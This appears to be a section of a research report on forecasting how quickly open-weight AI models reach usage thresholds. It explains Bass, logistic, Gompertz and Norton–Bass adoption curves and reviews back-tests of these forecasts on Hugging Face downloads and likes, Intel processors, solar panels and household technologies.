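The uptake lag ends when use of an open-weight model passes a threshold. Forecasters can estimate that date with adoption curves, which are formulas that extend the first weeks or months of usage data into the future. Curves that fit the same early data tend to give similar dates for passing a low threshold, but they can give very different estimates of the ceiling, the final number of adopters. Most adoption curves come from research on products that people buy once and keep, which is not how people use AI models.

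### The Bass model

The marketing researcher Frank Bass introduced the best-known adoption curve in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on sales of eleven products. In his model, some people adopt a product independently and others adopt it because earlier buyers did.

Let *F* be the share of all eventual adopters who have adopted by time *t*, and *f* the rate at which *F* is growing. The hazard, *f*/(1 − *F*), is the rate at which people who haven't adopted yet are doing so now. Bass assumed that it rises in a straight line as adoption spreads:

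*f* / (1 − *F*) = *p* + *qF*

Here *p* measures independent adoption and *q* measures imitation. With *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.5 per month, people who have not yet adopted do so at a rate of 2% a month at the start and 27% a month once half the population has adopted.

To get a curve over time, multiply both sides by 1 − *F*, which gives d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*). Collecting the terms in *F* on one side and integrating from *F* = 0 at *t* = 0 gives

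(*p* + *qF*) / (1 − *F*) = *p* e^((*p*+*q*)*t*)

and solving for *F* gives the closed form:

*F*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)) / (1 + (*q*/*p*) e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*))

Multiplying *F* by the ceiling *m* gives the number of adopters.

The peak is the moment when people are adopting fastest. The rate (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*) is highest when *F* = ½ − *p*/(2*q*). At that value the left side of the integrated equation equals *q*, so *q* = *p* e^((*p*+*q*)*t*), and the peak comes at

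*t** = ln(*q*/*p*) / (*p* + *q*)

With the same illustrative values, adoption reaches 10% of the ceiling after about 2.6 months, 50% after 6.3 and 90% after 10.5. The adoption rate peaks at ln(25)/0.52, or 6.2 months, when adoption is at 48% of the ceiling and rising by 13.5% of the ceiling per month. If *q* is smaller than *p*, the formula for the peak time gives a negative number, which means that adoption is fastest on the first day.

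Fitting the curve requires a few periods of data. If *N* is the number of adopters so far and *n* the number of new ones per period, the Bass equation becomes

*n* = *pm* + (*q* − *p*)*N* − (*q*/*m*)*N*²

A regression of *n* on *N* and *N*² gives three coefficients that determine *p*, *q* and *m*. The ceiling, *m*, depends on the *N*² term, which is tiny while *N* is small. Before a launch there are no data to fit, so *The Bass Model*, a guide to marketing models, suggests using similar past products or buyer surveys. For an open-weight model, the natural comparison would be an earlier release of similar size.

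### Logistic and Gompertz curves

The logistic curve is the Bass model with *p* = 0, so all adoption comes from imitation:

*N*(*t*) = *m* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t*−*t*₀)))

In the logistic model, adoption can't start from zero, because there would be nobody to imitate. While the number of adopters, *N*, is small, it grows almost exponentially at rate *k*. Growth is fastest at time *t*₀, when *N* is half the ceiling.

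The Gompertz curve has a different early phase:

*N*(*t*) = *m* exp(−*B* e^(−*Ct*))

The Gompertz curve's growth rate per existing adopter is *C* ln(*m*/*N*), where *N* is the number of adopters, *m* is the ceiling and *C* is a constant. This rate falls steadily as adoption grows. It halves between 1% and 10% of the ceiling, while the logistic curve's rate falls by only 9%. New adoption peaks early, at about 37% of the ceiling, and the curve then takes a long time to level off. The Bass curve starts with a steady trickle of independent adopters, the logistic with compound growth at a nearly constant rate, and the Gompertz with compound growth that is already slowing.

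*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) fits Gompertz curves to the spread of language technologies between 2020 and 2024. With time rescaled so that zero was the average date, the fit gave *B* = 0.927 and *C* = 1.31 and explained about 87% of the variation. The curve had therefore reached e^(−0.927), or about 40%, of its ceiling by the average date. The study contrasts this with mobile phones, personal computers and electric cars, which all spread slowly at first, unlike language models.

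The study measured availability, though, by adding up the speakers of every language with at least one openly available conversational model. One multilingual release can add the speakers of hundreds of languages to that total in a day, even if few of them ever try the model. The missing slow phase therefore reflects how developers release models, and uptake of any one of those models could still start slowly.

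### When a new release takes users from an old one

In the Bass model nobody ever leaves, so a single curve can't describe open-weight models that replace one another within months. Norton and Bass added replacement in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations* (1987). Each generation gets its own Bass curve, and the newer one draws users from the older. Shi and Chumnumpan, in *Modelling Market Dynamics of Multi-Brand and Multi-Generational Products*, give the equations for two generations:

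*S*₁(*t*) = *m*₁*F*₁(*t*) × (1 − *F*₂(*t* − *τ*))

*S*₂(*t*) = *F*₂(*t* − *τ*) × (*m*₂ + *m*₁*F*₁(*t*))

*S*₁ and *S*₂ are the numbers of people using each generation. *F*₂ is zero until the second generation is released at date *τ*. Without a successor, the first generation would have *m*₁*F*₁ users, but a share *F*₂ of them use the second generation instead. The second generation also attracts up to *m*₂ people who would never have used the first.

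Suppose an open-weight model could attract 100,000 users, and its successor, released six months later, could attract another 50,000. Adoption of each follows the Bass curve above, with *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.5 per month.

| Months since the first release | Users of the old model | Users of the new model | New model's users who would otherwise use the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45,400 | 0 | 0 |
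| 9 | 70,300 | 16,500 | 10,200 |
| 12 | 51,900 | 66,000 | 43,200 |
| 15 | 19,400 | 119,800 | 79,600 |
| 18 | 4,800 | 142,500 | 95,000 |

The old model keeps gaining users for about three months after its successor appears, because it still attracts more users than it loses. By month 18 it has almost no users, although the total number of people using either model has more than tripled since month 6.

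The last column combines people who switched from the old model with people who would have chosen it but went straight to the new one. *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* separates the two groups. The distinction is useful for forecasting private deployment because people who switched already have a machine set up, while those who skipped the old model may not.

Replacement on OpenRouter can be much faster than in this example. Weekly traffic on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell by 62% within about five weeks of its successor's release. If traffic would otherwise have stayed level, *F*₂ had reached 0.62 by then, whereas reaching that value takes more than seven months on the example's curve.

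The balance between replacement and new demand also varies by release. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) compared OpenRouter traffic before and after three launches in early 2025. Use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet grew as use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, declined, with no obvious change for rival models. Gemini 2.0 Flash grew just as quickly without a visible drop in use of any comparable model, so most of its traffic seems to have been new. In the equations, *m*₂ is small for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and large for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Fradkin also found that popular apps used several models at once, whereas Norton and Bass assign each user to one generation.

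A bigger problem is that most competition comes from other developers. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked the revenue of 358 open and closed model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. When a leading version lost revenue share, newer versions from rivals took about four fifths of it. The developer's own successors took between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely a developer's versions substitute for one another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lost three quarters of its share within four weeks of its successor's release, was therefore unusual.

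Shi and Chumnumpan extend the equations to competing brands and test them on Japanese mobile phone services. But each added brand and generation requires more parameters, and an earlier model they cite needed 16 parameters to describe pagers, mobile phones and cordless phones in Hong Kong. Zhang and colleagues counted between 48 and 74 comparable rival releases over the life of each of four leading AI models, far too many to give each release its own curve.

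Adding up the use of all sufficiently capable open-weight models avoids this problem, because the total then changes only when new demand appears or users switch to closed models.

### A curve borrowed from citations

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, forecast the number of derivatives that programmers make from a model by fine-tuning it. They adapted a formula for citations of scientific papers, which also tend to attract attention early and then fade. The expected number of derivatives *t* months after release is

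*c*(*t*) = e^(*λ*Φ(*x*)) − 1, where *x* = (ln *t* − *μ*)/*σ*

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which climbs from 0 to 1 as *x* increases. Fitness, *λ*, is how attractive the model is compared with others. Immediacy, *μ*, sets how soon attention arrives, and longevity, *σ*, sets how long it lasts.

Differentiating the formula shows that the number of new derivatives per month is proportional to *c* + 1 times a level of attention that eventually fades. Existing derivatives attract more, much like imitation in the Bass model. But growth slows because the AI model gets old, whereas in the Bass model it slows because few potential adopters are left. Slowing with age seems closer to what happens on Hugging Face, where a newer model can end interest in an old one long before every programmer has tried it.

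For example, a model with *λ* = 7, *μ* = 1.8 and *σ* = 1 has 31 derivatives after six months, 194 after a year and 608 after two years. Its ceiling is e^7 − 1, or about 1,096. Because *λ* is in the exponent, raising it from 7 to 8 increases the ceiling to almost 3,000.

A curve can follow the observed months closely and still have a meaningless ceiling. For Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model, Bhandari and colleagues estimated *λ* at 21.2. That implies a ceiling of about 1.7 billion derivatives, almost 900 times the total number of models on Hugging Face in August 2025.

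For ten of the 50 models with the most derivatives, the fit failed completely and returned the same three values, which look like defaults. The study attributes the failures to irregular growth, but all ten models came out in July 2024 or later, so they also had some of the shortest records.

### Where AI data break the assumptions

The Bass model counts each adopter once, at the first purchase. Lambert and Brand mainly measure adoption by cumulative downloads, which include repeat downloads. If a thousand servers each download a model every day and nobody new adopts it, the count still grows by 365,000 a year. In the regression for the Bass curve, *n* is then constant, so the coefficients on *N* and *N*² are zero and the regression gives no ceiling. The daily limit that Longpre and colleagues applied wouldn't change this, because each server downloads the model only once a day.

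*The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Norton–Bass marketing model can account for repeat purchases by multiplying each generation's ceiling by an average repeat-buying rate, and that a later version separates first purchases from repeats. An average rate works poorly for downloads, because a few changes in automated systems could shift it even if the number of users stayed the same.

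Token counts have a different problem, because use per person grows. The average OpenRouter prompt nearly quadrupled in length between early 2024 and late 2025, which amounts to growth of 6% or 7% a month even with no new users. Fitting a curve to tokens would attribute that growth to imitation and make *q* too high.

The ceiling also changes over time. In Zhang and colleagues' data, OpenRouter's traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, doubling about every ten weeks. A ceiling fitted to the first year would have been far too low by the third, even if it had correctly described everyone who was a potential user at the time.

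Measuring a model's share of the market removes the effect of market growth, but it can give a very different answer. The median leading version lost half its revenue share in the twelve weeks after its launch period and had about 4% of its original share left a year later. Yet among leading versions still on sale after a year, median revenue was only 8% lower, because the market had grown about twelvefold. Shares are better for studying competition between models, but the absolute amount of use, which can hold steady while share falls, matters more for the danger from a capability.

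Parameters fitted to the adoption of older language models don't transfer well to newer ones either. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 scientific papers that cite them, counting only papers that used a model in their methods. Use of each model typically rose, peaked and fell. The peak came about 3.4 years after release for models from 2020, but 1.5 years for models from 2023. On average, the time to peak was 27% shorter for each later release year.

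Some of this shortening could come from the data, which end in 2025. The analysis excludes models whose use was still rising, so it includes a 2023 model only if its use peaked within about two years. Trišović reports that the trend holds when the analysis sets a minimum age for models, which makes this less of a concern. A forecaster who used the 2020 timing for a 2023 model would have predicted the peak almost two years too late.

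The Norton–Bass equations treat the release date *τ* as given, but developers choose it. Mahajan and Muller (1996), in *Timing, diffusion, and substitution of successive generations of technological innovations*, applied a related model to IBM mainframes. They concluded that a company should release a new generation either as soon as it is ready or much later, once the old one has matured. Zhang and colleagues argue that because each release has a fixed cost, a developer waits until its unreleased model is far enough ahead of the one on sale. Developers of open-weight models also choose when to publish the weights. Z.ai, for example, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for eleven days.

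If developers time releases to replace models that are already fading, a decline that began before the new release will be attributed to it when a curve is fitted. In the OpenRouter data, a version's revenue share fell by about 23% in the four weeks after a comparable rival came out, compared with the four weeks before, and by about 21% in the rare four-week periods without such a release. It is therefore hard to tell from release dates alone how much a particular release took from its rivals.

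### Two ceilings from the same first points

Even perfect counts of people wouldn't be enough to determine the ceiling early on. The table compares two Bass curves. The first has a ceiling of 100,000 users, with *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.5. The second has a ceiling of 300,000, with *p* = 0.007 and *q* = 0.43, values chosen to fit the first curve over the first four months.

| Month | Users with a ceiling of 100,000 | Users with a ceiling of 300,000 |
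|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,556 | 2,611 |
| 2 | 6,573 | 6,564 |
| 3 | 12,631 | 12,481 |
| 4 | 21,223 | 21,184 |
| 6 | 45,431 | 50,923 |
| 8 | 70,810 | 101,629 |
| 12 | 95,166 | 225,341 |

The curves differ by at most about 2% in the first four months, far less than the noise in public download counts, so a forecaster with four months of data would have no good reason to prefer either. After a year, one is more than twice as high as the other.

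Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* why early data are a poor guide to where an S-shaped curve will level off. Early data show how fast adoption is growing but contain almost no information about what will slow it. Three exact measurements would determine a logistic curve, but only if the process really is logistic. They give the example of curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then slow down. Versions with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 start out identical, so even infinitely many exact measurements from that shared stretch wouldn't be enough to distinguish them.

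If the first users of open-weight models are programmers and the later ones are banks and hospitals, early adoption data would cover only the programmers. The number of banks that eventually adopt a model might depend on regulation or on how well the model fits their existing software.

*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) estimated a logistic curve's ceiling from data on its early and middle stages and found an extremely wide confidence region. Reporting only the best-fitting ceiling hides this uncertainty. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, such an estimate is also often too low, because fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early as the procedure allows.

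Van den Bulte and Lilien measured the bias for the Bass model in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997). The fitted ceiling was often close to the number of adopters at the last observation. In simulations under realistic conditions, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low and *q* 30% too high, even though the simulated data came from a Bass curve. When they added later data for twelve real innovations, each 10% rise in observed adoption raised the estimated ceiling by about 5%. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* later found that the estimates can drift in opposite directions depending on the true curve's skew, so there is no standard correction.

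The estimated peak also tends to fall near the end of the available data. *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model*, a textbook chapter, fits 35 quarters of iPhone sales and puts the peak at 35.8 quarters. The fit uses phones sold rather than the number of owners, so people who upgraded are counted more than once.

Information from outside the sales record helps in estimating the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and took five noisy measurements before its midpoint. Over 500 repeats, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known, though individual estimates varied much more. They suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound, unless growth probably began to slow very early, as it does on a Gompertz curve. For private copies of the largest open-weight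 models, the supply of suitable hardware can serve as an upper bound.

The unknown ceiling matters more when the threshold is high. Both curves in the table pass 20,000 users after about 3.9 months, so a forecaster could predict when use would reach that threshold without knowing which curve was right. With a threshold of 150,000 users, the uptake lag is nine and a half months on one curve, but the other curve never reaches that level.

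## How well adoption models have predicted the past

A back-test makes a forecast from data up to a past date and compares it with what followed. Few researchers have back-tested adoption models on AI, and the closest tests measure likes or downloads rather than how many people run a model. The Bass model had the largest error in each of three comparisons with other methods, on Hugging Face likes, Intel processors and solar panels. It is less clear how much the most accurate methods improve on a very simple forecast, such as assuming that downloads will continue at their current rate, because the comparisons didn't include one.

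### The DeepSeek-R1 forecast

Bhandari and colleagues fitted their citation curve to downloads as well as derivatives. From 20 days of data on DeepSeek-R1, they predicted that the model would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days of its release in January 2025. Lambert and Brand counted 24.8 million in May 2026, sixteen months after the release. The forecast was more than fifty times too high, even though the count included an extra year of downloads.

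It hardly matters which versions count as DeepSeek-R1. Adding the later version R1-0528 and two smaller models distilled from R1 brings Lambert and Brand's count to 62.9 million, about a twentieth of the forecast. In March 2025, roughly a month before the 75 days ended, all the language models that Lambert and Brand track had 339 million downloads combined.

The paper's appendix gives the unit as cumulative downloads, and by that measure the forecast was clearly wrong. The way the team counted downloads may explain the error. Hugging Face provided only one total per model, with no history, so Bhandari and colleagues began recording "daily total downloads" in September 2024. They don't explain whether that figure covered all downloads since release or only those from recent weeks, or how they converted it into a cumulative series.

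If they added the daily running totals together, they counted each download again on every later day. A model that gains 300,000 downloads a day has 22.5 million after 75 days, but its 75 running totals add up to 855 million, which is 38 times the true figure. The factor would be larger if most of the downloads came early. This error could explain most or all of the gap.

Alternatively, the team may have counted correctly and the curve may have extended a steep early rise much too far. The same formula implied 1.7 billion derivatives for one small Qwen model, so it can produce absurd totals without a counting error. The paper doesn't give enough detail to decide between the two explanations.

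Bhandari and colleagues did not back-test their forecast on later data held back from the fit. They called the fit reasonable because the curve ran close to the data they had used to draw it. They acknowledged that the curve fitted the downloads of other models poorly, and attributed this to records that began well after those models came out. This doesn't explain the poor fit for DeepSeek-R1, which came out after the team had started recording.

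Their work on derivatives also lacks a test on later data, and the fit failed for some important models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the most downloaded model in its size class, and several versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. In the same data, 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of all fine-tuned models, so a method could work for most base models and still miss most fine-tuning activity.

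### Five days of likes

*Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) back-tests a forecasting method called CDLF on Hugging Face data. Cold-start forecasting means forecasting for a product with little or no history. CDLF is a neural network that generates many possible futures for a product from its description, the histories of similar products and any early data. "Diffusion" in the title refers to a technique for generating data, also common in image generators, not to the spread of products.

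Zhou and colleagues used a daily record of Hugging Face's list of trending models from July 2023 to June 2025. They chose 12 language models, including DeepSeek-R1, Llama 2 and Mixtral. These had 44 unbroken spells on the list, and the researchers kept the 24 that lasted at least ten days. They gave each method data from the first five days of a spell and tested how well it predicted the number of new likes on each of the next five.

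The paper compared CDLF with the Bass model and three newer methods. TiGo-ETS combines forecasts from the life cycles of similar products. A quantile regression forest averages many decision trees to predict a range of outcomes. The Bayesian nonparametric model infers the curve's shape from the data instead of assuming a formula.

| Method | Average error (log scale) | Error in peak daily likes | Error in total likes |
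|---|---|---|---|
| CDLF | 0.38 | 55 | 180 |
| TiGo-ETS | 0.45 | 70 | 220 |
| Quantile regression forest | 0.49 | 78 | 240 |
| Bayesian nonparametric model | 0.52 | 85 | 260 |
| Bass | 0.58 | 95 | 300 |

The first column measures errors in the natural logarithm of daily likes, with one added to each count because zero has no logarithm. CDLF's error of 0.38 means its forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, and the Bass model's 0.58 means a factor of about 1.8. On a day with 100 new likes, a typical CDLF forecast might be 68 or 146, and a typical Bass forecast 56 or 179.

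The histories of similar models helped CDLF most. Removing them raised its error from 0.38 to 0.43, while removing the model's description raised it to 0.40. The description covered only the developer, the model's size and whether users had to accept terms before downloading.

This is the closest published test of forecasting for open-weight models, but it is an easy version of the problem. All 12 models were already prominent enough to trend. Keeping only spells of ten days or more also gave the forecasters the information that interest would last, which they wouldn't have had on day five. A spell can begin long after a model's release, and the same model can have several. With 24 spells and no margins of error, the order of the middle three methods could easily be due to chance.

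Likes are also a weak sign of use, since someone can like a model without downloading it. The test shows that using the record of earlier releases improves forecasts of attention over the next few days. It provides no evidence on whether any of these methods can predict, two or three months ahead, when a model will pass a threshold of use.

### Intel processors

Zhou and colleagues ran the same comparison on much more data, the weekly orders for 86 Intel processors, with up to 187 weeks for each. The table gives the average error in units per week.

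| Method | 1 to 8 weeks ahead | 9 to 16 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| CDLF | 14,520 | 19,960 |
| TiGo-ETS | 17,160 | 23,610 |
| Quantile regression forest | 21,020 | 26,980 |
| Bayesian nonparametric model | 26,780 | 33,810 |
| Bass | 30,820 | 35,120 |

Orders averaged 43,370 a week. In the first eight weeks, the Bass model's error was about 71% of that average, and CDLF's was 33%. For weeks further ahead, the errors were 81% and 46%, so CDLF's advantage was smaller.

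The five methods ranked in the same order as in the test on likes, which makes the Bass model's last place more convincing. CDLF's first place deserves more caution, because Zhou and colleagues designed it and had more reason to tune it than the other methods. They had no such stake in TiGo-ETS or the Bass model, and TiGo-ETS had 44% less error than Bass at the shorter range, 33% less at the longer range and 22% less on likes.

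Processors resemble open-weight models in that their makers replace them with better versions, businesses buy many of them, and demand for an old one falls when a new one arrives. But the median processor in the data had a life of 109 weeks, whereas the median leading AI version on OpenRouter lost half its revenue share in the twelve weeks after its launch period. An eight-week forecast therefore covers a small part of a processor's life but could cover most of the period in which an AI model leads.

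### Simple forecasts for six large models

Neither of these tests included a forecast that simply continued the current rate. Lambert and Brand's download counts for six models above 250 billion parameters allow a rough test of such a forecast, by using each model's count after 7 or 30 days to predict its downloads after 90 days.

The constant-rate rule assumes that downloads will continue at their average daily pace so far. Qwen3.5 397B had 258,000 downloads after 7 days, so the rule predicts 258,000 × 90/7, or 3.3 million, by day 90. The similar-models rule multiplies a model's count by the median growth of the other five models over the same period. Their median growth between day 7 and day 90 was 22.4-fold, so this rule predicts 5.8 million for Qwen3.5 397B. The actual count on day 90 was 6.4 million.

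| Model | Actual downloads after 90 days (millions) | Constant rate from day 7 | Similar models from day 7 | Constant rate from day 30 | Similar models from day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 6.4 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 10.5 |
| GLM-5 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 20.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
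| GLM-4.7 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

After a week, the similar-models rule missed by an average factor of 1.6, compared with 2.1 for the constant rate. After a month, the constant rate did better, missing by a factor of 1.5, compared with 2.0 for the similar-models rule. More data made one rule better and the other worse, which is a sign that six models are too few to prove much. The similar-models rule also had an unfair advantage, because it used the 90-day counts of models released at about the same time or later, which a real forecaster would not yet have had.

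Still, with one week of data, both rules came within a factor of about two for five of the six models. Both badly underestimated the sixth, Kimi K2.5, which spread furthest. The constant-rate rule would have predicted its millionth download 70 days after release, but the model reached that number between day 14 and day 30. Someone watching for dangerous capabilities would care most about a model that spreads this widely.

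Even three months of data can be too little to forecast downloads well. A constant-rate forecast made on day 90 would have been at least twelve times too low for DeepSeek V3.2, because of its late jump to 16 million downloads. If automated downloads caused much of that jump, someone who accurately predicted the number of users could still have forecast far too few downloads.

### Ceilings that rise as data arrive

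Research on older products shows more systematically how forecasts change as data accumulate. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien found that the Bass model's estimated ceiling rose about half as fast as observed adoption. With each 10% rise in adoption, the estimate of *q* fell by 10% and the estimate of *p* rose by 15%. If those rates held while adoption doubled, the estimated ceiling would rise by about 43% and the estimate of *q* would fall by more than half.

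In Van den Bulte and Lilien's simulations, the bias in the estimates depended on the noise in the data, the number of observations and how far adoption still had to go. A forecaster with few, noisy counts of a newly released AI model has all three problems. When they made the adoption model more flexible by adding parameters in an analysis of six innovations, the estimates drifted more.

They concluded that the biases were large enough to make long-term prediction with Bass-type models problematic. Predictions of when adoption will pass early thresholds may be less affected, because the errors partly cancel. In the earlier example of a Bass curve with a ceiling of 100,000 users, suppose the estimates are as far off as they could be in the simulations, with the ceiling and *p* 20% too low and *q* 30% too high. The fitted curve then passes 20,000 users after 4.1 months instead of 3.9, and 50,000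 after 6.4 months instead of 6.3. But it never gets above 80,000, which the true curve passes after about nine months.

One remedy is to start from parameters estimated for earlier products. In *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990) collected 213 applications from 15 articles. They related the parameters to the type of innovation, country, model form and estimation method, and used Bayesian updating to combine these results with new data.

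Such a scheme gives more weight to the more certain source. Suppose earlier products had an average *q* of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the estimate from early data on a new product is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.2. Weighting each by the inverse of its squared uncertainty gives the old average four times as much weight, so the combined estimate is 0.48. As more data on the new product arrive, the standard error of its estimate shrinks and that estimate gets more weight.

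This should prevent some wild forecasts, and it fits the finding that histories of similar models helped CDLF. But the meta-analysis is not itself a back-test, and its 213 applications are not all independent, because several researchers used the same data. If most of the original estimates of *q* were too high for the reasons Van den Bulte and Lilien give, averaging them would not remove the bias.

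### Solar panels

Souyris, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems*, tested five models on household solar panels in Austin, Texas. They fitted each model to 33 quarters of data, from the start of 2004 to early 2012, and predicted the number of new installations in each of the next five quarters.

| Model | Average error (households per quarter) | Average percentage error |
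|---|---|---|
| Households weigh installing now against waiting | 31.9 | 15.6% |
| Hazard model | 41.5 | 21.8% |
| Households anticipate future costs but not neighbours' choices | 48.2 | 26.4% |
| Households consider only the present | 78.2 | 43.4% |
| Bass | 106.2 | 47.2% |

The best model simulates each household's decision from the cost after rebates, the savings on electricity and the number of homes within a mile that already have panels. It assumes that households consider how these will change. The hazard model uses similar data to estimate each household's chance of installing panels in a given quarter, but doesn't assume that they look ahead. The Bass model uses only the city's total for each quarter.

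Souyris and colleagues attribute the result to the early stage of adoption in Austin. The Bass model had more than eight years of data, and its forecast was still off by almost half. A long record evidently isn't enough for an accurate forecast if adoption is still at an early stage, which matches what Van den Bulte and Lilien found in their simulations.

The 15.6% figure probably overstates the household model's accuracy, because Souyris and colleagues tried 30 versions and chose the one with the lowest error on the same five quarters they used for the comparison. The Bass model's last place doesn't depend on that choice, though, because even the worst of the twelve versions in the main comparison missed by only 85.5 households a quarter.

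A close fit to past data doesn't show how well an adoption model forecasts. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fits both the Bass and logistic curves to home solar installations from June 2016 onwards. The estimate of the Bass parameter *p* was consistent with zero, and the Bass curve becomes logistic when *p* is zero, so the two curves described the data equally well. That result doesn't show whether either could have predicted the following year's installations.

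The adoption of solar panels is a better analogy for the purchase of hardware to run large models privately than for the uptake of a single open-weight model. A household pays thousands of dollars for panels and keeps them for decades. A company that buys hardware for large models also pays a lot at once, compares the price with its expected savings, and may wait if it expects prices to fall. The analogy is poor for a single model because a programmer can switch models in a minute, and a company that already has the hardware needs to do little more than download each new one.

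### Household technologies

All the methods so far need either early data on a product or the history of similar ones. Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026) tried to do without either in *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*. In 2022 they asked 678 American adults which of 65 consumer technologies their household owned, and had them rate the technologies they knew on qualities such as usefulness and ease of use. They later collected the same ratings from two AI models. To predict the share of people who owned each technology, they fitted a statistical model to the other 64.

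A forecast that used only the technology's age missed by an average of 14.4 percentage points. Adding the human ratings cut the error to 12.0 points. Ratings from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cut it to 7.5 points, and ratings from Claude Opus 4.7 cut it to 7.1 points.

The AI models may have had an unfair advantage because they rated the products in 2026, when it was publicly known which ones had caught on. To check, Vartanova and colleagues compared older and newer versions of the models on 16 recent products. The newer versions did not consistently give higher ratings to products that had since succeeded. The researchers couldn't run this check on the original 65 products because every version's training data already included their outcomes.

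A second survey in 2025 allowed a harder test, which was to predict how much ownership of each technology had changed since 2022. Assuming no change gave an average error of 3.23 points. Forecasting from each technology's age and its 2022 ownership reduced the error by only two-thirds of a point, to 2.56, and adding ratings from any source made almost no difference.

The ratings could therefore help predict how common a product was, but not how fast it was spreading, which is what an uptake lag depends on. Adoption of most of the 65 technologies barely changed in those three years, so there was little change to predict. Use of an open-weight model can change more than that in a week. For a new model, the fair equivalent of the no-change forecast is one that assumes a constant daily rate, which did well after a month in the test on six large models.

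Vartanova and colleagues also published predictions for 2027, which no one can check yet. For a wristband that records conversations for an AI assistant, ratings from Opus 4.7 imply that 0.58% of people will own one, and those from GPT-5.5 imply 1.38%. For a home plastic compactor, the figures are 0.88% and 2.70%. The two sets of ratings had almost the same error in the back-test, but the predictions they produce for a new product can differ threefold.

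In their review of earlier work, they also point out that forecasts based on similar products often lack data on failures. The tests on AI models share this weakness. Zhou and colleagues used models that had trended, and Lambert and Brand chose notable releases. A forecaster who had learned only from these models would have overestimated how widely Llama 4 would be adopted.

### Adoption across countries

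The longest records track adoption by country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that newer technologies spread faster. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. The lag averaged 41 years overall, but fell from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 ones.

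Some of that fall may come from censoring. Countries that haven't yet adopted a technology invented in 2005 have no measured lag for it, so its longest lags are missing from the data. But a decline also appears in much older data. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, reports that countries converged three times as fast on technologies developed since 1925 as on earlier ones.

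These studies describe past adoption but don't test forecasts of it, and the lags they report are a poor guide to how quickly open-weight models spread. Railways and electricity grids took decades to build in each country, whereas anyone with an internet connection can download a new model on the day it is released. Forecasters can't extrapolate an uptake lag of weeks from an average of 41 years, even though that average is falling.

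Two findings by Comin and colleagues are more likely to apply to AI. The ranking of countries was very similar from one technology to the next, so past adoption may help to predict where private use will grow first, even if it can't predict when. They also found that a logistic (S-shaped) curve no longer fit once they measured how heavily people used a technology, rather than just how many had adopted it. Token counts also measure how heavily people use a technology, so a forecaster has little reason to expect them to follow an S-shaped curve, even if the number of users does.

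## What makes the lag longer or shorter

A past lag is a good guide to the next one only if its causes stay the same. Falling costs and copying help developers of open-weight models catch up, while a shortage of chips holds them back. Decisions about what to release can suddenly lengthen or shorten the lag.

### Falling training costs

Training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper every year, because chips do more computation per dollar and better algorithms need less of it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that this has two effects. More developers can afford any given capability (the "access effect"), but every developer, including the richest, also gets a better model for the same money (the "performance effect").

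In their model, a developer that invests *i* dollars gets performance

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *f*ₕ converts dollars into computing operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Both improve over time. A large company reaches a new capability first, a smaller one reaches it later, and eventually individuals do, but by then the large company has something better. Cheaper training therefore spreads each capability without necessarily closing the gap.

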